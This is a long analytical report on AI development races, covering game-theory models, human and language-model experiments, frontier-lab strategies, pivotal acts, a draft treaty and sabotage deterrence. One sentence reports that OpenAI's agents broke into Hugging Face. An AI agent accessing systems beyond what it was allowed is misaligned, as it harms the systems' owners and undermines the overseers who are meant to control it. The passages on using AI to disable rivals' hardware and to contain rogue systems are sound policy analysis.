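The number β measures how strongly earnings drive imitation. If both teams earn the same, the probability that one copies the other is one half, and it rises as the other team earns more. Occasionally a team also tries a strategy at random.

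In a short race, the prize matters far more than the revenue from each round, so the smaller amounts drop out. A team's average earnings per round, measured in units of *B*/*W*, are then:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team** | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

The *s* appears in the second row because an unsafe team reaches the prize in fewer rounds and so earns more per round.

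Teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*/2. That gives the first threshold:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Imitation follows a different rule. In a large population, it favours the strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe teams. Adding across each row gives 1/2 for safety and 3(1 − *p*)*s*/2 for cutting corners, so safety has the advantage only when

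*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast, the thresholds for the probability of disaster are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, teams earn more by cutting corners, and unsafe development spreads. Above 78 per cent, they earn more by being safe, and safe development spreads. Between the two, in the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though every team would earn more if all were safe. At 60 per cent, for example, each team earns 0.5 if all are safe and 0.3 if all cut corners, but an unsafe team racing a safe one earns 0.6.

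The zone contains both games from the start of this report. With *s* at 1.5, a team facing a safe rival does better by cutting corners than by being safe too only when *p* is below 67 per cent. Between 33 and 67 per cent the teams are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and from 67 to 78 per cent they are in a stag hunt, where imitation tends to lead them to the worse outcome. An agreement needs trust throughout the zone, but it needs a sanction only below 67 per cent.

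More competitors make the dilemma worse. For *N* teams, Han and colleagues found that the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1/(*N* × *H*ₙ × *s*)

where *H*ₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five teams it is 94 per cent, while the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include one unsafe team, and that team wins.

In the Han model, a disaster can take away a team's winnings but can't leave it worse off than losing the race. Han and his co-authors also tested disasters that wipe out a safe rival's earnings, and the short-race thresholds didn't change, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to wipe out. In Polborn's model and Carlsmith's example, a catastrophe is far worse than second place. The Han model's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much extinction risk would persuade real developers to stop.

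### Conditional cooperation in short and long races

Conditional cooperators in the Han model develop safely in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't help in a short race, where the threshold remains 78 per cent.

In the model, retaliation doesn't stop an unsafe team from winning because it comes one round late, which is the shortest possible delay. The unsafe team gains a small lead before the conditional team responds. Both then move at the same speed, so the unsafe team keeps its lead and takes the whole prize. How quickly real developers would have to respond is a separate calculation.

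In a long race, the revenue from each round matters more than a distant prize, and reciprocity becomes much more useful. Han and colleagues often assume a market worth 4 per round, precautions that cost 1, an unsafe speed of 1.5 and no chance of an unsafe team being caught. With these values, unconditional safety spreads only when the probability of disaster is above 64 per cent, while conditional safety spreads above 25 per cent because an unsafe team soon loses its advantage over a rival that copies it.

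The 25 per cent figure somewhat overstates the benefit of conditional safety because it assumes that a team which retaliates by cutting corners faces no disaster risk of its own. In a version where a disaster wipes out both teams' earnings, the threshold rises to 50 per cent for conditional safety and 74 per cent for unconditional safety, so reciprocity still helps, but by less.

When outsiders are likely to catch unsafe teams and make them lose that round's revenue, a team that stays safe can do better than one that retaliates. The safe team gets the market whenever its rival is caught, and it can't be caught itself.

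With the same values, teams in a long race can also be more cautious than is good for them when the probability of disaster is between 25 and 50 per cent. Conditional safety can spread from 25 per cent upwards, but teams earn more by cutting corners whenever the probability is below 50 per cent. Han and his co-authors conclude that a regulator should know which kind of race it faces before it intervenes.

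Developers disagree about how long the race will last. A company that expects years of competition for customers has more to lose from its rivals' retaliation than one that expects the first automated AI researcher to decide the outcome. Askell and colleagues thought the case for a definite finishing line was speculative, and that development might be a perpetual effort to stay ahead.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

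If matching a holdout isn't enough in a short race, a majority can try to slow the holdout down. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added teams that develop safely and sanction any rival that cut corners in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. The sanction slows the rival, but it also somewhat slows the team that imposes it.

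Suppose a sanction sets back the punisher and the unsafe team equally. If it is strong enough to stop the unsafe team altogether, it also stops the punisher, but the punishing strategy still has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, from 33 per cent upwards. Weaker sanctions give it the advantage in only part of the zone. In a race of 100 steps with *s* at 1.5, a sanction that slows each side by one step per round lowers the threshold from 78 to about 60 per cent.

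In that last case the unsafe team still wins, but at a third of its former speed, so the race takes about three times as long. The sanction works because the model measures success by average earnings per round, which a longer race lowers. A holdout that cared only about finishing first would mind the delay less, so the sanction would restrain it less than the model implies.

Teams can also reward each other for safety by sharing knowledge or staff. This helps against unsafe teams only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. Teams that accept help without giving any always do better than the givers, so givers stay rare. Even so, givers make it easier for safe teams to displace unsafe ones. Han and colleagues found sanctions at least as effective as rewards in most of the dilemma zone, except when a reward slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more.

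Punishment backfires when the danger is low. If the probability of disaster is below 33 per cent and *s* is 1.5, the teams earn more by being fast, but efficient punishers can still drive out the fast teams. Rewards didn't cause this over-regulation in the model, so Han and his co-authors consider them the safer choice while the risk is unknown. They consider punishment the stronger choice when the risk is clearly high.

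Their calculation of what is best includes only the teams' own earnings. Sanctions could be justified at a lower risk of disaster if a disaster would also harm the public. But a holdout that believes the danger is small will see a sanction as over-regulation, and may suspect that its rivals are using safety as an excuse to get ahead. The punishers in the model respond only to unsafe behaviour, but Han and his co-authors acknowledge that real competitors may interfere with each other for worse reasons.

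Pledges offer a way around the problem. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira let teams choose whether to promise safety, and sanctioned those that broke their promise. They found that this led to good outcomes across the short-race cases they studied, whereas punishing all risky development could do harm. Such pledges would help a majority hold its own members to their promises, but would give it less influence over a company that never signs.

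A majority may not need to persuade everyone at once. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed teams on networks where each raced only against its neighbours. On a square grid, where each team had four neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the original model. On networks where a few hubs had many connections and many teams had few, unsafe development fell markedly under almost all conditions. It fell further when a team's neighbours also tended to be connected to each other.

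This may be because a hub's neighbours copy it. In the dilemma zone, a safe hub surrounded by safe neighbours earns more than an unsafe hub surrounded by unsafe neighbours, so safe hubs are more likely to last. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen interventions on a minority could therefore move a whole population towards safety.

This result probably applies better to the wider AI industry than to the frontier. Thousands of smaller firms may follow the practices of a few large ones. The leading developers all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population, where the network made no difference.

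### What people do in these games

In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish a free rider. They had 240 students play in groups of four. Each student began a round with 20 units of money and could invest some in a joint project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 while the investor lost 0.6 overall.

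In half the rounds, players could pay one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed after every round, so a punisher would never meet the offender again and couldn't profit if that person later invested more. Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, and most punishment fell on people who had invested less than average. Investment rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over those without it.

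The experiment supports the idea that cautious people will pay to restrain others, even when they gain nothing themselves. But its conditions made restraint easier. Everyone could see what the others had contributed, each punishment cost the target three times what it cost the punisher, and the target couldn't retaliate immediately or refuse to take part. An AI developer that holds out may be able to hide, retaliate or stay beyond the majority's reach.

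*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports a later experiment in which pairs of people played a version of Han's race model. A safe choice advanced a player by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

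The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent if all of them had been.

Under these rules, the whole prize goes to whoever is even slightly ahead, so minor cheating can undo an agreement between two careful players. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safety end up with 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice and the other doesn't respond, the cheat finishes half a step ahead and takes the full prize, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it. The cheat's expected payoff is about 99 units.

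Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and neither held up. People acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest pattern was reciprocity. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. A player's own previous choice made no reliable difference. Reciprocity helps a majority that can start out safe, but it works against one that has already begun to race.

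The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safety, a player who was ahead was less likely to switch to the unsafe option. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded first-round choices. They tested these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

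People also responded much less sharply to risk than the evolutionary model predicted. With its standard settings, the model predicts unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent, but actual players made no such switch. The model fitted the data better only when earnings had little influence on which strategies spread. The exact thresholds in these models are therefore poor guides to how people behave near them.

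### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game. They compared 420 sequences of play from seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Each model tended to stick to a few patterns of play, whereas people used all the patterns the researchers identified.

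These differences are weak evidence of how careful the models, or the companies that built them, would be in a real race. Changing a model's instructions to describe a more risk-seeking executive raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, which also raises doubts about how well models understand the race.

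Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily as the group grew, although Han's formula might lead one to expect that they would. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players, so the trial can't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

### Would a few calculating companies behave differently?

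The obvious objection to the evolutionary models is that they describe a population of teams that copy whoever earned more. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they employ strategists, anticipate each other's moves and can negotiate. Han also co-authored all the evolutionary models and both AI-race experiments described here, so the agreement between them is less independent than it might seem from the number of papers.

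Part of the reply is that the dilemma doesn't depend on imitation. Suppose that *N* self-interested companies in a short race have all agreed to be safe. Each can expect a share of 1/*N* of the prize. One that secretly cuts corners wins the whole prize with probability 1 − *p*, and gets it *s* times as fast. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(*Ns*)

With *s* at 1.5, the threshold is 67 per cent for two companies and 87 per cent for five, compared with 78 and 94 per cent under imitation. Companies that calculate rather than imitate would keep an agreement at somewhat lower levels of danger, but much of the dilemma remains.

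The same calculation gives the size of the penalty a majority would need. If the probability of disaster is 60 per cent, two companies can hold each other to an agreement with a penalty of a little over a sixth of what a cheat expects to win. With five companies, the penalty must exceed two thirds of that amount, because an honest member receives only a fifth of the prize and so gives up much more by not cheating.

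Companies that look ahead also have options that imitators lack. They can explain their intentions, agree on inspections and respond to a breach before the violator benefits from it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model look ahead, and they can stop together if each quickly sees what the other is doing. The evolutionary models may be too pessimistic about how well companies can respond to a breach, because their conditional teams can't react until a round is over.

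The Han model probably makes holdouts look easier to win over than they would be. Every team in it faces the same payoffs and the same probability of disaster, so an unsafe team is one that hasn't yet found a reason to copy the others. Real developers disagree about how likely disaster is. A company that puts the probability at 10 per cent won't follow a majority that puts it at 60, however successful that majority is. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the company would conclude that racing is best for everyone, and the majority would have to persuade it otherwise or make racing unprofitable.

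## The view that cautious developers must stay at the frontier

A cautious majority can make racing unprofitable for a company that sees little danger only if it has some power over that company. The majority may lose that power if it slows down while the company carries on. Some people who fear advanced AI therefore conclude that cautious developers have to keep building it.

Anthropic was founded on this reasoning. Amodei writes that building AI too fast is reckless, while not building it means giving up its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He has also applied this reasoning to states, arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*).

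### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out this strategy in 2022. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every runner. A runner who hurries may set off a mine, but if careful runners go too slowly, a less careful one may overtake them and set one off.

Karnofsky counts a company or government as cautious if it takes seriously the risk that AI systems will pursue dangerous aims of their own. He hopes that cautious actors will together have the power, at any given time, to contain incautious ones, either by preventing the deployment of dangerous systems or by preventing deployed systems from causing a catastrophe. If their defences were good enough, they could therefore tolerate an actor that remained incautious.

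Karnofsky gives no formula, but his condition amounts to

*C*(*t*) > *k* × *I*(*t*) at every time *t*

where *C* is the combined strength of the cautious, *I* is that of the incautious, and *k* is how many times stronger the cautious need to be.

Suppose there are six equally strong developers, five of them cautious, and *k* is 3. Together, the five start with five times the holdout's strength. If they stop improving while the holdout doubles its strength every four months, their advantage falls below 3 after about three months and disappears after about nine. They therefore have to keep the pause short or slow the holdout too. Real strength is a mixture of computing power, money, staff and AI systems, which nobody can add up this precisely. But the cautious developers' advantage has to stay at *k* or above the whole time, because regaining it later would not undo a catastrophe.

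Karnofsky's proposed actions affect different parts of the condition. Threat assessment, measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI systems are, can persuade an incautious developer to become cautious. If two of the six developers are incautious, the other four have twice their combined strength. Persuading one of the two gives the cautious developers five times the strength of the one that remains.

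Standards and monitoring can slow developers who remain unpersuaded. Karnofsky imagines several leading companies promising not to deploy systems that fail a safety test. A company that refused to make this promise might struggle to attract staff and customers, and governments might later turn the standard into law. He accepts that standards could instead slow careful companies and let others overtake them.

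Defensive use of AI lowers *k*. Safe systems could find and patch security holes before dangerous systems exploit them, and could monitor for dangerous projects. Alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, reduces the extra effort that caution requires. Even if safety added only 10 per cent to the effort of building a system, Karnofsky would worry about how many developers might skip it.

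Cautious developers must also protect their models from theft, since a thief who copies a model's weights immediately gains much of the developer's strength. Karnofsky recommends sharing safety methods widely and more dangerous knowledge only with trusted parties, although he expects the two kinds of knowledge to overlap.

Karnofsky also warns that *k* could be very high, meaning that dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times the resources. Cautious actors would then have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment, and he thinks governments might need to use cyberattacks or threaten military force to do it.

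A developer that stays at the frontier must eventually decide whether to deploy a powerful system that may be dangerous. Karnofsky calls the danger of deploying it "action risk" and the danger of leaving deployment to others "inaction risk". Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rival is 60 per cent likely to deploy a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing one. The inaction risk is then 12 per cent, so deploying looks slightly safer.

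That comparison assumes that the developer's system would stop the rival's, and being first reduces the danger only if it does. If it doesn't, and the two risks are independent, going ahead raises the total risk to about 21 per cent.

### How one company's practices might spread

Amodei hopes to influence other developers by example as well as by strength. He calls this a race to the top. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defines it as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get other companies to adopt them. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

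He describes recruitment in the most detail. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Publication is more direct, since other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to oversee the industry better.

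This could work even on a company that thinks the danger is small, if it competes for the same staff or customers. It would have much less influence on a state project that recruits elsewhere, and almost none on a small group running an open-weight model.

The evidence for the recruitment channel comes mainly from Amodei, and it supports the strategy of Anthropic, the company he runs. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice to improve their chances of getting a job at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

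Some evidence from outside Anthropic comes from embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny. In December, thezvi wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

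Anthropic's promise to pause its own development, which it withdrew in February 2026, could have cost it far more. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that cheap practices spread more easily than expensive ones in a race to the top.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. thezvi takes this as a reason not to lead, because a company that races towards superintelligence to set an example encourages others to race too. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the added speed.

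### How to spend a lead

The amount of safety work a lead allows depends partly on how fast the nearest rival moves. Suppose a developer is 13 weeks ahead and stops improving its models for six weeks to work on safety. If the rival moves at *r* times its usual speed during those weeks, the remaining lead is 13 − 6*r* weeks of progress at the rival's usual speed.

| Rival's speed during the six weeks | Lead left |
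|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 weeks |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 1 week |
| 2.5 times as fast | None: the rival is 2 weeks ahead |

If the rival keeps going at 1.5 times its old speed after the developer resumes at normal speed, it closes the remaining four-week lead in another eight weeks, 14 weeks after the pause began. Without the pause, catching up would have taken 26 weeks, so the six weeks of safety work let the rival catch up 12 weeks sooner.

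A developer can also misjudge its lead. If it is really only four weeks ahead, a six-week pause leaves it two weeks behind even if the rival doesn't speed up.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a race in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up, a situation they call Subversion. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, they found that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, rather than when its chip supply falls. If that holds outside the model, convincing a rival of the danger would protect a leader's pause better than export controls would.

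The benefit of a lead depends on how much safety work the developer can do before rivals catch up. Karnofsky thought a lead of several months could allow a huge amount of alignment research if AI systems did much of the work. If these systems made researchers ten times as productive, six weeks would yield more than a year of work at the old rate. But a rival could use similar systems to build more capable models, so automation might also shorten the lead.

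Amodei's figures suggest that a leading developer can't gain enough time for alignment work by slowing down on its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Yet in his September essay he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Even if American companies used up their whole lead over China, they would gain a year at most. He therefore wants companies in democracies to coordinate first, and their governments to seek an agreement with China.

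### If one leader stopped everyone else

In the most extreme version of this view, a single developer uses its lead to end the race. Supporters call this a pivotal act, meaning one action large enough to turn humanity away from a dangerous course. The AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out their argument and rejects it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022).

According to this argument, AGI could cause human extinction unless its developer aligns it very carefully. Even if the first developer succeeds, one of the other projects will probably build an unsafe system eventually if they continue. The first developer should therefore use its AI to shut them down by force, for example by destroying their chips.

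Critch accepts that the danger is real but rejects the conclusion, because the developer doesn't have to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them.

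Critch also argues that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A team that expects to use force against others will find it hard to work with them, and may come to distrust its own members. If the team gains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use that system before competitors can respond. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that other developers would fear the plan and become more desperate to build a powerful system first.

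Carlsmith's example of two countries illustrates how much this fear might matter. Country A holds back if it is more than 46 per cent confident that country B will do the same. If A expected B to use force against it after winning, and so saw B's victory as no better than extinction, that threshold would rise to 59 per cent.

One commenter on Critch's first post doubted that demonstrations would move governments to act. Governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though scientists have shown what it can do. The commenter thought a ban on dangerous AI would be harder still, because the danger is less obvious and far more money is at stake. The commenter also thought that aiming to act alone made success many times more likely, even allowing for rivals' reactions, but later conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping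 AI development over the following year.

Another commenter asked what the winner would do after destroying everyone's chips. Governments would treat the winner as an enemy and rebuild the factories, so the winner would need to defeat them, replace them or win them over. An AI that could do this safely might be no easier to build than a fully trustworthy one, and the plan might be no easier than persuading governments. This is a serious problem for the proposal because its supporters prefer it on the grounds that they think it is easier.

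Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could achieve the same result through smaller acts. One of his examples is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with devices that disable equipment running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose example of a pivotal act was burning all AI chips, objected in the comments that an immune system would need coercion too, because somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter feared that unnecessary steps would slow the most safety-conscious projects, which would probably already be slower than the rest.

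A more modest proposal in the comments on the first post comes closer to an agreement among a cautious majority. Developers would sign a contract to stop their projects if the first one to build AGI asked them to, and that developer would promise to treat the others well. It would then need to stop only those who refused to cooperate. The other signatories would still have to trust a promise they might no longer be able to enforce.

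### Why every entrant can call itself the exception

The central objection to staying at the frontier is that each cautious entrant adds another racer. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if no team knows its own or any other team's capability, adding a fifth team raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 60 per cent, using the skill and enmity values from the earlier table. The newcomer would have to reduce enmity by a fifth to cancel that increase. But in Polborn's model extra players can lower the risk, so theory doesn't show that another entrant must raise it.

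Every developer can also make the same case for itself. If five developers each join because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Karnofsky acknowledged that a developer would easily be biased towards thinking its own systems are safer than others'. Even a small bias can lead a developer to join when it should wait. In the earlier example, the developer put its own risk at 10 per cent and the inaction risk at 12 per cent, but it should have waited if its true risk was 15 per cent.

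Anthropic's success makes this bias harder to rule out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic went public in November and was soon worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its investors now have a large financial interest in the belief that it can stay ahead safely.

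Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, answered the objection in a later essay. He agreed that the world would be better if few people were building AI, but argued that staying out wouldn't achieve this, because most developers don't share the fear of catastrophe and would carry on anyway. By 2025 he also doubted that developers wanted to slow down. He argued that a careful company can fund safety research and develop practices for others to copy. He thought it could avoid speeding up the race much if it never released anything more advanced than its rivals already had.

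Anthropic no longer meets that last condition, because its model took first place on a leading index in November. Amodei defends the company differently in his November essay, writing that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but sees no explanation of how it would know that it had to stop. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants legislation that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

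## The view that states must compel the holdouts

A voluntary agreement binds only those who join it. Amodei's call for legislation starts from this point, which people with very different plans also accept. A government can fine a company, shut it down or imprison its directors whether or not they agreed to any rules.

A government's laws usually apply only within its borders. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time a pause by only one or two countries would gain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, they thought, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but restrained nobody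 else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only catching up with today's best models. They don't claim to know how long building superintelligence would take.

States have no common authority to appeal to, so those that want to bind a foreign holdout have to offer it something, threaten it or calm its fears.

### A treaty against superintelligence

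Drafts of a global ban have existed for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote a more detailed version.

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the working rules limit the computation used in training. Engineers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs.

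| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using models like R1, but nobody could train another at that scale.

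Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group hiding below the limit could break the main rule only slowly.

Better methods would erode that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 80 times as much today. They therefore want members to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and to check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to make the treaty last without these restrictions.

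The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of a technical body. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. These rules seem to let each country block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by leaving both countries free to watch each other with satellites and intelligence services.

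A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would have to help with reasonable measures against dangerous AI development there, or at least not obstruct them. Members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could disrupt the project. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

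Scher and colleagues set a harder standard than nuclear diplomats have met. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and experts generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI agreement could not allow even one such exception.

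A coalition led by the United States and China could probably compel a smaller state that depends on them for trade and chips. It could also restrain companies and small groups through the governments of the countries where they work. It could do little if the American or Chinese government held out, because those two governments would be the enforcers.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also acknowledge that a country with plenty of chips could break the agreement quickly, leaving the others little time to respond. To the objection that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, they answer that a private race would concentrate far more power in perhaps one to ten people.

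The case for a treaty is less developed than the case that AI is dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. To justify stopping AI development by treaty, advocates must also show that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues supply part of that argument, writing that chips will spread while governments wait and that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. A government that considers the danger remote still has little reason to accept a halt that might last decades.

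### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A superpower that refuses a treaty might still respond to a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because each state would expect this, none would try.

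The saboteurs could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, they could attack the power supply or the data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, but here rivals threaten to stop a project before it succeeds.

How reliable the sabotage must be depends on what the racing state hopes to win. Suppose it would gain *G* from success and lose *C* if its rivals sabotaged the project, compared with not racing. If they stop it with probability *q*, it expects (1 − *q*)*G* − *qC* from racing. The threat therefore deters it only if

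*q* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If the state expects to gain as much from success as it would lose from sabotage (*G* = *C*), its rivals need just over a 50 per cent chance of finding the project in time and stopping it. If it expects to gain nine times as much as it would lose, they need more than a 90 per cent chance.

That requires very good intelligence. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite image doesn't show what the chips inside are computing, or whether researchers have found a more efficient method. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist today, but fear that governments will build them as they recognise the stakes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest more transparency and inspections to reduce the uncertainty. Recruiting an employee may also be easier than interpreting an image, although a state that expects this will keep its most sensitive project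 small. Sabotage also delays a developer less if the developer keeps copies of its model elsewhere.

Both sides also need to know what would trigger an attack. AI capabilities grow gradually, and no accepted test identifies the last safe model. Rivals that wait for clear proof may act too late, but if they act early, ordinary commercial training becomes a reason for attack. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human work, is a natural place to draw the line, but developers automate their research gradually too. One reply is that a vague threat can still deter, because a cautious state will stay well away from a line it can't see. But a less cautious state may cross the line without realising it.

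The most serious objection is that a government might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war and escalate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a state that believes its survival is at stake might accept even a risk of nuclear war. That belief could be wrong. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way might attack over a private company's training run that the US government had nothing to do with.

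Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also argue that this kind of deterrence already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, clear rules would make an existing danger more manageable. Experts disagree about the risk of preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place the estimates of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and those of other analysts at the low end.

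The threat could sway a rival state, or a large company under its protection, because both have expensive facilities to lose. It would hardly affect a small group running an open-weight model on a few rented machines. It could backfire against a state that races mainly because it distrusts the others, by giving that state a reason to hide its work and speed up.

### Paying a laggard to stop

Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, and his co-authors have modelled a deal in which technological leaders share technology with laggards, who agree in return to hold back.

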